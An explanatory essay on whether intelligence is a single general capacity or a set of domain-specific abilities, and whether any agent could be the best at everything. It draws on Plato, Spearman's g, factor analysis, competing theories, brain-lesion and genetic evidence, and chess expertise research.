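# Is Intelligence General or Domain-Specific, and Can Anyone Be the Smartest at Everything?

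## What it means to be generally intelligent, and to be the smartest

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to solve problems and reach goals by thinking. People have long disagreed about whether it is a single general capacity or a collection of largely separate abilities. A second question, whether any person, animal, machine or extraterrestrial being is, or could be, the most capable at everything, depends on the answer to the first. Psychologists have argued over the matter since mental tests spread in the early 1900s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up when they built programs that beat everyone at one task but could not do others.

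The argument is much older than the tests. In Plato's *Apology* (22c–e), Socrates describes questioning the craftsmen of Athens. As he expected, they knew many fine things that he did not. But each of them, because he practised his own craft well, also believed he was very wise in "the other most important matters", and Socrates thought that this folly obscured the wisdom they had. The craftsmen inferred from their skill in one thing that they were skilled in others. Socrates rejected that inference on the basis of some conversations, which are weak evidence either way.

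Hippias of Elis, a teacher who charged for his lessons, went further than the craftsmen. In Plato's *Hippias Minor* he says that since he began competing at Olympia he has never met anyone better than himself in anything. Socrates then reminds him (368b–d) that he once boasted in the marketplace of being the wisest of men in the greatest number of arts. As proof Hippias had listed what he once wore to Olympia, all of it his own work: an engraved ring, an oil-flask, sandals, a cloak and a tunic. He had also brought epics, tragedies and prose. Most of this shows only that he could do many things, since making his own sandals did not make him better at it than the sandal-makers. But as Socrates retells it, Hippias also said that he had come to Olympia excelling everyone else in his knowledge of calculation, geometry and astronomy, of rhythm and harmony, and of many other things.

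### Agents, domains and intelligence

An *agent* is anything that pursues goals and can do so better or worse. The term covers people, crows, chess programs, companies and research teams, which makes them easier to compare. Computer scientists have never agreed on what it means. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The earliest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, includes anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still found no standard definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't count anything without a goal as an agent. Goals are the part of the definition that matters for comparing abilities, because nothing can do well or badly without one.

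A *domain* is a set of tasks that require similar knowledge and skills, such as chess, medical diagnosis or finding one's way around a town. An agent's *ability* in a domain is how well it does there, and its *breadth* is the number and variety of domains in which it is competent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality, which is close to breadth, on six levels that run from no ability in any domain to ability in all human cognitive tasks. They put AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, on the second-lowest level, although they credit it with complete mastery of its game. They put ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, two levels higher because it could translate, give advice and look things up, even though it had not completely mastered any domain.

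Intelligence is harder to define. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and some of these already assume an answer to whether intelligence is general. The psychologist Arthur Jensen defines it as a general factor that runs through all types of performance, while Anne Anastasi, also a psychologist, defines it as "not a single, unitary ability" but a composite of several functions. No experiment could decide between the two, because each is true by definition. Edwin Boring's definition, that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, avoids this disagreement but excludes every creature that cannot take the tests.

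Legg and Hutter combined the features that kept recurring in the list: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This definition has the advantage of covering any agent and considering only results, whether they come from one all-purpose mechanism or five hundred specialised ones. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) start from a very similar definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* and deny that general intelligence is a unified capacity.

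Many psychologists would disagree with them. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Fifty-two professors signed the statement. Gottfredson had invited 131 people, of whom 100 replied in time. Of the 48 who declined, four disputed the concept of general intelligence. The idea was therefore probably common among intelligence researchers in 1994, but the count is a poor survey of their views. Gottfredson assembled the list of invitees within days, ten people refused without giving a reason, and she warned against drawing inferences about who had declined.

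### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls intelligence "general" may be making any of four claims. The first is *breadth*, that a single agent is competent in many domains. The second is *correlation*, that across a population, agents who do well in one domain tend to do well in others. The third is a *common mechanism*, that the same machinery inside an agent produces its performance in all those domains. The fourth is *supremacy*, that one agent is the best in every domain.

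Understanding correlation requires some statistics. If five pupils score 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 on a vocabulary test, their mean score is 10. The *variance* measures how spread out the scores are, and is the average of their squared differences from the mean. Here the differences are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, so the variance is 4. Its square root, 2, is the *standard deviation*, a typical distance from the mean in the same units as the test. Standard deviations make scores on different tests comparable. The pupil who scored 13 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a person with an IQ of 130 is two above it, on the usual scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. By Gottfredson's figures, about 3% of Americans score above 130.

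Now suppose the same pupils, in the same order, score 7, 9, 10, 13 and 11 in arithmetic. To find the *correlation* between the two tests, we multiply each pupil's distance from the mean on one test by the distance on the other, average the five products (which gives 3.2), and divide by the product of the two standard deviations (2 × 2 = 4). The result is 0.8. It would be 1 if the two sets of scores rose together in a straight line, −1 if one fell in a straight line as the other rose, and 0 if there were no straight-line trend. Its square, 0.64, is the share of the variance in one test that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. When all the tests in a varied batch correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*. They summarise it with a *general factor*, or *g*, whose cause is disputed.

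Even with a correlation of 0.8, no pupil came first in both tests. There are other ways for one claim to be true and the other false, as an imaginary market in pocket devices illustrates. Each device contains three unrelated programs: a calculator, a chess player and a route planner.

If the manufacturer picks each program at random from a stock of decent versions, every device has some breadth but no common mechanism. Performance on the three jobs is uncorrelated, since a device with an excellent chess program is no more likely than the others to have an excellent calculator. Only by luck would one device be the best at all three.

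Next, suppose that every version in stock is bad, and that expensive devices tend to get the less bad ones. The abilities now correlate across devices, though no device is competent at anything and the best device at chess may not be the best at finding routes. Price is a shared reason for the differences *between* devices, which is easy to confuse with a shared mechanism *within* one of them.

A common mechanism can also exist alone. If every device ran the same learning program instead of the three separate programs, and had one hour of practice to divide between chess and routes, the same mechanism would produce both abilities. But devices that spent longer on chess would be worse at routes, so the correlation would be negative and no device would lead at both. If an hour were too short to learn either, there would also be no breadth. Supremacy can exist alone too. If the devices again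 had bad programs picked at random, one might happen to receive the least bad version of all three. It would be the best on the market at everything without being good at any of it, and in a large market one such device would barely affect the correlations.

A few real cases come close. Eratosthenes, who ran the library at Alexandria in the third century BC, wrote on geography, mathematics, philosophy, chronology and grammar. According to *Eratosthenes of Cyrene*, a biography on the history of mathematics site MacTutor, his contemporaries judged that he fell just short of the highest place in each subject. They nicknamed him Pentathlos, after the all-round athletes, and Beta, after the second letter of the Greek alphabet. (Another MacTutor biography says he may have been called Beta simply because he was the second chief librarian.) If the first account is right, he had breadth without being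 the best in any field. Bats are the reverse, excelling at one task without having breadth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do, as calculators are better at arithmetic, and they add that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

*Lovers*, a short dialogue attributed to Plato, is about whether breadth like Eratosthenes' is worth having. A cultivated young man holds that a philosopher should know something of every art. Socrates compares such a person to a pentathlete, who loses to runners at running and to wrestlers at wrestling but beats ordinary athletes, and so is "just next to the top in everything". He then asks whether a sick man would send first for this philosopher or for a doctor. The young man concedes that he would send for the doctor, and that a ship in rough weather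 would need a pilot first. The argument depends on Socrates' stated premise that a specialist is always available, because on a ship without a doctor, the philosopher's lesser knowledge of medicine would be valuable.

### Three senses of "smartest"

Being the smartest can mean more than one thing. An agent might be the best in every domain, so that nobody equals it at chess, diagnosis, or anything else. Or it might have the highest weighted total, calculated by multiplying its score in each domain by a number for how much that domain counts, then adding up the results. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a total of this kind for AI systems, with ten cognitive abilities that each count for 10%, though people disagree about whether any choice of weights is more than arbitrary.

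The remaining sense is dominance. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent dominates it. The term, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, comes from welfare economics, where (as LessWrong's *pareto efficiency* page explains) an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. In a comparison of agents, domains take the place of people. Here are three agents with scores out of ten:

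| Agent | Chess | Diagnosis | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 7 |

C dominates A, with the same score at chess and higher scores elsewhere. C also dominates B, with the same score at navigation and higher scores elsewhere. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is better at chess and worse at the rest.

Whether A or B is smarter depends on how the domains are weighted. With equal weights, B wins by 19 points to 18. If chess counts double, A wins by 27 to 24, and A leads whenever chess counts more than 1.25 times as much as each other domain. The scores don't determine which weighting is right. But C has the highest total under any positive weights, because its lead over A is three times the weight of diagnosis plus three times the weight of navigation, and its lead over B is four times the weight of chess plus the weight of diagnosis.

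Even so, C does not hold sole first place in every domain, because it ties with A at chess and with B at navigation. Sole first place in every domain is the most demanding of the three senses, and an agent that achieves it also dominates every other agent. An agent that dominates every other agent has at least a share of first place in every domain and the highest total under any set of positive weights. An agent with the highest total under one particular set of weights need not dominate the others or hold sole first place in every domain.

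Hippias's two boasts differ in this way. If he never met anyone better than himself in anything, he was at least tied for first in every domain among the people he had met. Being the wisest in the greatest number of arts only requires being first in more arts than anyone else, so he could claim that even if other people were better than him in several.

Being Pareto optimal is a far smaller distinction than any of these. Without C, both A and B would qualify. So does anyone who is the outright best at one thing, however bad they are at everything else. John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* uses sport as an example. There is only one best table tennis player and one best 100-metre sprinter, but any number of people can be Pareto optimal at the two together, each with a slightly different mix of skill in them.

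### How finely to divide the domains

The comparison so far assumes a fixed list of domains, and changing the list can change the result. If chess in the table is split into openings and endgames, with the old score as the average of the two, A's 9 might be a 10 in openings and an 8 in endgames, while C has 9 in both. C then no longer dominates A, although neither of them has changed. Splitting a domain can end an agent's lead in everything but can't create one, because if C is at least as good as A in every part of a domain, C's average is at least as good too. Wentworth's essay treats a whole field such as macroeconomic modelling as a single skill, and he notes that breaking it into several would only strengthen his case.

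There is no agreed point at which to stop dividing thinking into separate domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the standard scheme for human abilities, which most major IQ tests follow. It has three layers: one general factor at the top, a set of broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. A person might rank first in a group on the general factor and still trail in many of the narrow abilities. If all of thinking is one domain, someone must be the best at it, barring a tie. But if every small task is its own domain, probably nobody is the best at everything, since most people know where things are in their own kitchen better than someone who has never been there, however intelligent.

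## The general factor in human test scores and what might cause it

The evidence that different mental abilities correlate goes back to a 1904 study by the English psychologist Charles Spearman, which began with the twenty-four oldest children at a village school in Berkshire. He tested three senses in each child, alone at his house, asking which of two notes was higher, which of two grey cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. He made the differences smaller until the child got only about eight answers out of ten right. For intelligence he used other people's rankings. The school supplied one by cleverness at lessons, and the two oldest pupils each ranked their classmates by "sharpness and common sense out of school". All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, averaging 0.38.

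Spearman thought the true correlation must be higher than the observed 0.38, because measurement error lowers any observed correlation. The rankings of intelligence correlated with each other at only 0.55, and the three sense tests at 0.25. His correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two figures, which gives 0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25), or slightly more than 1. He concluded that what the sense tests had in common was the same as what the rankings had in common. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1, as it should have done. But with so few children, the result depends heavily on small errors in the inputs. If the sense tests had correlated at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the corrected correlation would have been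 0.87.

Spearman also studied a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. He compared their examination places in four subjects, adjusted for age, with their ear for pitch and their rank in music:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
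| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, and in almost every column they fall steadily from top to bottom. Oddly, the boys' rank in music correlated more strongly with their rank in classics than with their ear for pitch. The pitch figures come from only the 22 boys who took music lessons.

Spearman developed his *two-factor theory* from this pattern. In this theory, a person's score on any test combines a general ability, *g*, common to all tests, with an ability specific to that test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with *g*. If the tests have only *g* in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 correlate at 0.54.

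Anyone can test this without knowing the loadings. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same product each way, because each product contains all four loadings once. In the table, the correlation of classics with French times that of English with mathematics is 0.53. Pairing classics with English gives 0.52, and with mathematics 0.47. These products are fairly close for one small school.

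Larger data sets fitted less well. The psychologist Cyril Burt found that factors besides *g* were needed, because some pairs of similar tests correlated much more than *g* alone allowed. By 1927 Spearman had reluctantly accepted that groups of tests share abilities of their own. There was a hint of this in his first study, where two Latin exercises had something in common that two French ones lacked. He also mentioned, as an exception, that the best musician in the preparatory school was far from the top intellectually, which bears on whether anyone can be the best at everything.

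### How to calculate a general factor

One way to summarise a table of correlations is to find its first *principal component*, the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between people. Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, and their scores are in standard deviations, so each test has a variance of 1 and the total variance is 4. Since the tests are interchangeable, the best weights are equal.

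When scores are measured in standard deviations, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances plus twice the correlation of each pair. Here the four variances add up to 4 and the six pairs add 2 × 0.5 each, so the variance of the sum is 10. Larger weights would increase the variance of any total, so the method requires the squared weights to add up to 1. Each of the four equal weights is therefore a half, which divides the variance by four and leaves 2.5. This is the first *eigenvalue*. It is 62.5% of the tests' total variance of 4, and the other three components account for 0.5 each.

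A percentage like this overstates how much the tests have in common. If the four tests did not correlate at all, the first component would still capture 25% of the variance, because it can always reproduce one of the tests. It also includes some of the variation specific to each test. *Factor analysis*, the related method that Spearman pioneered, is designed to exclude that variation. In the example, it gives a factor with a loading of 0.71 on every test, since 0.71 × 0.71 is 0.5. This factor accounts for 50% of the variance rather than 62.5%.

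In batteries of tests, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60% for the first principal component. In a Scottish sample who took the eleven parts of a Wechsler IQ test for adults, the correlations between parts ranged from 0.14, for repeating digits and assembling objects, to 0.72, for vocabulary and general information. The general factor accounted for 48% of the variance overall, but for 69% in vocabulary and only 23% in matching digits to symbols. So even in a test designed to measure intelligence, about half of the variation comes from narrower abilities or chance.

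The general factor hardly depends on which battery people take. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) puts the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.30 and cites correlations of 0.99 between the general factors of different batteries. According to Krakauer, the positive correlations also hold across populations and cultures, and there is some evidence of a general factor in mice. Agreement between batteries is good evidence that they rank people in nearly the same order, but weaker evidence that they cover all of thinking, because psychologists tend to use the same kinds of short problem in them.

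The general factor, *g*, describes differences between people, so it can show that a person ranks higher or lower than others but not what percentage of their mind consists of *g*. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no general factor, however intelligent they all were.

### Separate abilities and the hierarchy

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone thought a single factor hid more informative abilities. He gave people 56 tests, and from their scores he identified seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning. His early method assumed the factors were uncorrelated, and he believed his results refuted Spearman. A reanalysis then found that *g* could explain the results just as well.

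Thurstone later allowed his factors to correlate, which made a compromise possible. If people who reason well also tend to be good with numbers and words, the seven abilities have a positive manifold of their own, and a general factor can be extracted from them just as it can from the tests. Whether this result supports Spearman or Thurstone depends largely on whether one cares more about the general factor or the seven abilities.

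Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided general ability in 1941 into *fluid* intelligence, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised* intelligence, which is what they have already learned. He and his student John Horn later added other broad abilities, but no general factor above them. John Carroll restored the general factor in 1993, after surveying decades of factor analyses. The standard three-layer scheme, called Cattell–Horn–Carroll, combines their work.

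Researchers still disagree about how many abilities belong in the lower layers. *Beyond Simple Averaging* lists 16 broad abilities. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* lists nine, with more than a hundred narrow abilities below them, and treats the scheme as a framework that researchers can extend.

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected the hierarchy. He proposed eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist. He argued for separate intelligences partly because brain damage can destroy one ability and spare others, and because some people are extraordinary at music or drawing but struggle with almost everything else. He also argued that schools and IQ tests reward language and logic and neglect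 the other intelligences.

But when researchers have measured Gardner's intelligences, the scores have correlated positively, with especially clear links between language, logic, mathematics and spatial ability. Spearman's table already included musical ability, which correlated 0.63 with classics. These correlations are a serious problem for the idea that the intelligences are independent across people. They are less of a problem for the idea that the intelligences rely on different parts of the brain, because separate mechanisms can still vary together, as the programs did in the expensive and cheap pocket devices.

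Robert Sternberg proposed only three kinds of intelligence: analytical, which tests measure; creative, which produces new ideas; and practical, which deals with everyday situations. He complained that research on *g* concentrates on analytical problems at the expense of the other two kinds. To his surprise, his own measures of all three correlated highly. Still, this doesn't make creative and practical tests redundant. Even a correlation of 0.7, which is high for this field, would leave about half of the variance in one ability unexplained by the other.

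### Four explanations for the same correlations

A factor may be a cause of test scores or only a summary of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indices. Several mediocre thermometers rise and fall together because the temperature, a real quantity, acts on all of them. An economic index summarises many figures but does not cause any of them. Everyone in the debate accepts that *g* summarises test scores, but they disagree about whether it also reflects a real quantity that causes them.

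On the *common cause* view, some property of the brain varies between people and affects every kind of thinking. Spearman suggested a sort of mental energy, and the later candidates that Krakauer lists include processing speed, neural efficiency and a network connecting the parietal and frontal regions of the brain. If such a property has a loading of 0.71 on each of four tests, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that, after a century, there is still no consensus about what the property is.

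Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between tests do not require a general factor. In his *sampling* theory, the mind consists of many small elements, and each test draws on some of them. Imagine 1,000 elements whose strengths are unrelated to one another. Each test uses 500 of them, picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. Two tests share 250 elements on average, since half of the elements in one are also in the other. The shared elements make up half the variance of each test, so the correlation is 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5.

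Four such tests produce the same table as the common cause, with the same eigenvalue of 2.5 and the same loadings of 0.71. But no general ability is involved, and a battery of twelve tests would probably have no element that all of them used. Thomson's theory also passes Spearman's check with the pairs of tests. A test's loading is the square root of the share of elements it uses. A test that uses 81% of them has a loading of 0.9, one that uses 36% has a loading of 0.6, and the two correlate at 0.54, as they would if *g* were real.

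Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended *g*, objected to sampling theory because the correlations between tests do not follow the expected overlap in the elements they use. Some very narrow tests have high loadings. Scanning a picture and scanning one's memory can correlate highly although the tasks seem unrelated, while repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust these findings are. The findings also don't rule out sampling in general, because nobody knows in advance which elements a task uses, and tasks that look different may share more than they seem to. But if the elements can be chosen afterwards to fit any pattern of correlations, the theory is hard to test.

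*Process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, makes sampling more specific. It identifies the most widely shared elements as *executive* processes, such as controlling attention while holding something in mind. Reasoning tests use many of these, along with processes specific to one domain, such as picturing shapes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that, in this theory, no single process is necessary for every item on every test. The general factor is therefore a result of the overlap, not an ability in its own right.

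As *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* describes the theory, a person can compensate for a weak domain-specific process with another from the same domain. Somebody who is bad at picturing a rotated shape might describe it by its edges, for instance. But a strong executive process cannot make up for a weak one. Someone who keeps losing track of the question will do badly on it however well they ignore distractions, and the same weakness will lower their scores on many other tests.

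The remaining explanation, *mutualism*, is about how abilities grow. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other during development. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, for example, and a child who reasons better can work out the meanings of more words. They borrowed their mathematics from ecology, where it describes populations of species that benefit one another:

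dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and aᵢ is its growth rate. Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on the person's genes and environment, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The part before the plus sign describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at the limit. The part after it adds the help from every other ability. Growth stops when the two parts cancel out, leaving each ability at its own limit plus the contributions from the others: xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

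If four abilities each have a limit of 10 and help one another with a strength of 0.16, all four end up at about 19.2. If one child's limit for vocabulary is 12 instead, that child finishes 2.3 points higher in vocabulary and 0.5 points higher in each of the other three. When the limits vary equally and independently across a population of children, every pair of finished abilities correlates at 0.5, which gives the same table again. Van der Maas and colleagues state the general result that equal helping effects and a single factor with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances.

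Researchers therefore can't distinguish between these theories using a table of correlations, however many people and tests it includes. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, make the same point about the usual practice of checking which statistical model fits the scores best. The theories are not mutually exclusive, and van der Maas and colleagues think all of them may be partly right. To learn more, researchers have to look at what happens when an ability changes.

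### Evidence from brain damage

Protzko and Colom used injuries to small areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to test whether abilities strengthen each other. If two abilities do, destroying one should weaken the other. In the example with four abilities, losing vocabulary completely would eventually lower each of the other three from 19.2 to 14.7. But small injuries to the cortex impair one ability without impairing others that normally correlate with it.

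They conclude that this evidence is inconsistent with mutualism and with theories in which tests share a sample of processes. It fits two kinds of common-cause model, the hierarchy and the *bifactor* model. In the bifactor model, every test reflects *g* as well as a narrower ability that is unrelated to *g*. One version of Thomson's theory may also fit the evidence.

Mutualism's equation describes how abilities grow. A large vocabulary might help a child learn to reason without being necessary for reasoning afterwards, so a defender of mutualism could accept all the evidence from injuries and still keep the theory. The objection works better against a version in which abilities support one another throughout life.

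The local deficits are also hard to explain by a simple common cause. If one physical property underlies all thinking, damage to it should lower every ability at once, so it can't be located in any small area whose loss impairs only some abilities. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, investigated where it might be. They used results from 23 tests to estimate the general ability of 473 patients with localized brain damage, as well as their narrower abilities in language, memory, processing speed and visuospatial tasks. They then compared these estimates with the locations of the damage.

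Low general ability was associated with damage where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and with damage to the left hemisphere's white matter, which carries connections between regions. Based on estimates of which connections each injury had cut, low ability was also associated with widespread disconnections, most strongly between the left temporal lobe and the frontal and parietal lobes. So the general factor seems to depend on communication between regions rather than on a single region. The left side may stand out because many of the tests involve naming, repeating or understanding words, and most people's language depends mainly on the left hemisphere.

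Sozer and colleagues also mapped the narrower abilities with and without *g*. A bifactor model fitted the scores better than one with only correlated abilities. Once they separated out *g*, the maps for the different abilities overlapped significantly less, and some abilities had a distinct location only then. These results partly support both sides, since the same patients show a general pattern and specific ones. They don't show whether the general pattern has a single cause, because damage to connections that many tests happen to use would look much the same.

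Brain imaging has led others to an explanation closer to Thomson's. *Fractionating Human Intelligence*, a paper by Adrian Owen and colleagues, attributes different components of intelligence to different brain networks. In simulations based on imaging data, a general factor appeared because individual tasks used several of these networks.

### Evidence from genes and from children's development

Researchers use genetic data to test whether the same DNA variants affect performance on different tests. Procopio and colleagues combined the results of seven mostly nonverbal tests taken by adults in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, with those of five language and reading tests taken by children and young adults. Sample sizes ranged from about 11,000 to more than 330,000 people per test. On average, the genetic effects on any two tests correlated at 0.45, and a general genetic factor accounted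 for 46.8% of the genetic variance. This factor was much more strongly related to verbal and numerical reasoning (a loading of 0.92) than to reaction time (0.26).

The tests also formed clear groups within this general pattern. The genetic correlations averaged 0.84 among the language tests and 0.59 among the others, but only 0.32 between the two sets. Removing the general factor lowered the average correlation to −0.07. An average near zero is unsurprising, because the factor is fitted to capture whatever the tests share. But the correlation between verbal-numerical reasoning and a test of switching between sequences fell from 0.75 to −0.62, which suggests that some variants that help with one of them may, apart from their general effect, hinder the other.

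These results make it unlikely that the positive manifold comes only from schooling or familiarity with tests. They are weaker evidence for *g* over its rivals than they might seem, because the rivals can explain genetic correlations just as they can explain correlations between test scores. Genes that affect a common cause would produce genetic correlations, but so would genes that affect an element used by several tests. In a mutualist model, a gene that raised the limit for vocabulary would raise reasoning as well.

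A more direct test of mutualism is to follow children over time and see whether those who pull ahead in one ability later gain in another. In a 2026 study, Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times on fluid intelligence and on learning associations, and concluded that each ability strengthened the other.

Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, dispute this. They did not have the original data, so they fitted five statistical models to simulated data with the same correlations, which is enough for this type of analysis. The type of model Ren and colleagues had used suggested that the ability to learn associations raised later fluid intelligence, but the effect in the other direction was not statistically significant. Reversing time in the model should have reversed the sign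 of a real effect, but it did not. A model of the changes between tests showed no effect in either direction, and a model in which neither ability influenced the other fitted the data very well.

Sorjonen and colleagues have raised similar doubts about a 2017 study by Kievit and colleagues, which reported that vocabulary and reasoning help each other in adolescence and early adulthood. All of this removes some of the best direct support for mutualism but doesn't disprove it. A modest effect could easily have gone undetected in a sample of 160 children, and the example above needed a strength of only 0.16. Observational studies may never settle the matter, because a change that affects both abilities, such as getting a better teacher, can look like one ability helping the other.

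The psychologist Gilles Gignac raised a different objection, that the general factor is already stable from about the age of three. He argued that if abilities become correlated by helping one another, the correlations should be weaker in young children. Van der Maas and colleagues report that a rebuttal showed his main premise to be incorrect. They also say that mutualism has an advantage over a bare *g* because it explains why intelligence in early childhood is a poor guide to later intelligence, and why genetic influence increases with age. These explanations are some evidence for mutualism, but the facts were already known when the theory appeared, and a successful new prediction would be more convincing.

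The general factor is very well supported as a summary of test scores, but no particular cause of it is. The brain injuries are evidence against a single centre of intelligence and for at least some separate mechanisms. Most of the evidence would fit a mind with many partly separate processes, including some that nearly every difficult task requires.

### Whether abilities are less correlated among able people

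Spearman suspected that the general factor, *g*, accounts for less of the variation in test scores among the most able. If he was right, their profiles will be more uneven, and the person who comes first on one test will be less likely to come first on the others. Psychologists call this idea *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, after the economic principle that each extra worker on a field adds less to the harvest than the last. On this view, each extra amount of *g* adds less to performance on any given test.

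Looking for the effect by comparing correlations in an able group and an average one can mislead, because correlations shrink in any group whose members are unusually similar. In the example where every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, *g* supplies half the variance of each test. If people are selected so that the variance of *g* is halved, *g* supplies 0.25 and everything else still supplies 0.5, so the correlation falls to 0.33, even if their minds work no differently. Spearman recognised the problem in 1904, when he discussed a study of Columbia University students whose test results barely correlated with their marks. He explained this partly by saying that the students were already a selection of the most able, and so resembled each other too closely.

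One way round this is to test whether the relationship between *g* and test scores is a straight line or a curve. With a straight line, a given difference in *g* makes the same difference to a score at every level, but if the law is true, the line should flatten towards the top. In 2013 the psychologist Matthew Reynolds compared the two using the Differential Ability Scales, a battery of tests for children, and found that a curve described the scores better.

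Another approach uses the Flynn effect, the rise in average test scores over the twentieth century. If greater ability weakens the correlations, they should have weakened as scores rose. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports mixed results from Austria. The correlations weakened over about 20 years in representative samples of the population. But among air force pilots and air traffic controllers, whom the armed forces select strictly for ability, they did not weaken between 1992 and 2016, even though scores rose on eleven of twelve subtests.

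The results from the pilots and controllers don't refute the law. Both groups were well above average from the start, so if the weakening happens mainly between low and average ability, their later gains would have had little effect on it. The changes in the wider population don't prove the law either, since schooling and familiarity with tests changed during the same years. The effect is plausible, but these studies leave its size uncertain, especially among the very few people who might compete to be the best at several things.

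Process overlap theory gives a reason to expect some effect like this. If weak executive processes limit performance on many different tests, people with poor control of attention will score low on nearly all of them. Once people's attention is good enough for the tests, further improvements matter less, and the remaining differences in scores come mostly from domain-specific skills.

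## Expertise, and how little of it carries over to other domains

Intelligence tests consist of short, unfamiliar problems, but adults have spent years practising most of what they do well. Many psychologists think that expertise is specific to a domain, meaning that it consists mainly of knowledge about that domain and that this knowledge is of little use elsewhere. Much of the evidence comes from chess, because players' ratings measure skill more precisely than anything available for doctors or mechanics.

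### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what made chess masters better than weaker players. Masters considered better moves, but they did not consider more of them or look further ahead. They could also put almost every piece back in its place from memory after seeing a board for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. They used positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, and also boards on which they had shuffled the pieces at random. These are the average numbers of pieces that each player put on the right square after one five-second look:

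| Player | Real position | Shuffled position |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 |
| Good amateur | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 |

The master did better than the others only when the board had not been shuffled, so a better memory in general can't explain his advantage. Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only about five items in mind at once, but that a master's items are larger. A master has stored many *chunks*, familiar groups of four or five pieces, and needs to remember only a label for each. With five chunks of four pieces, he can remember twenty pieces. Shuffling the board breaks up the groups, so the master has to remember single pieces like everyone else.

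They timed the players to find where one chunk ended and the next began. The players put pieces down in quick bursts, separated by pauses of two seconds or more. Pieces in the same burst tended to defend each other, stand side by side, or share a colour or type. The master also did well on positions he didn't recognise, so he was not just recalling whole games. In a later set of nine positions, he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in the four he recognised and 79% in the other five.

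Chess masters are usually estimated to know around 50,000 chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces, and Simon and Chase thought reaching a high level took about ten years of intense practice. On this account, a master recognizes a good move much as a reader recognizes a word.

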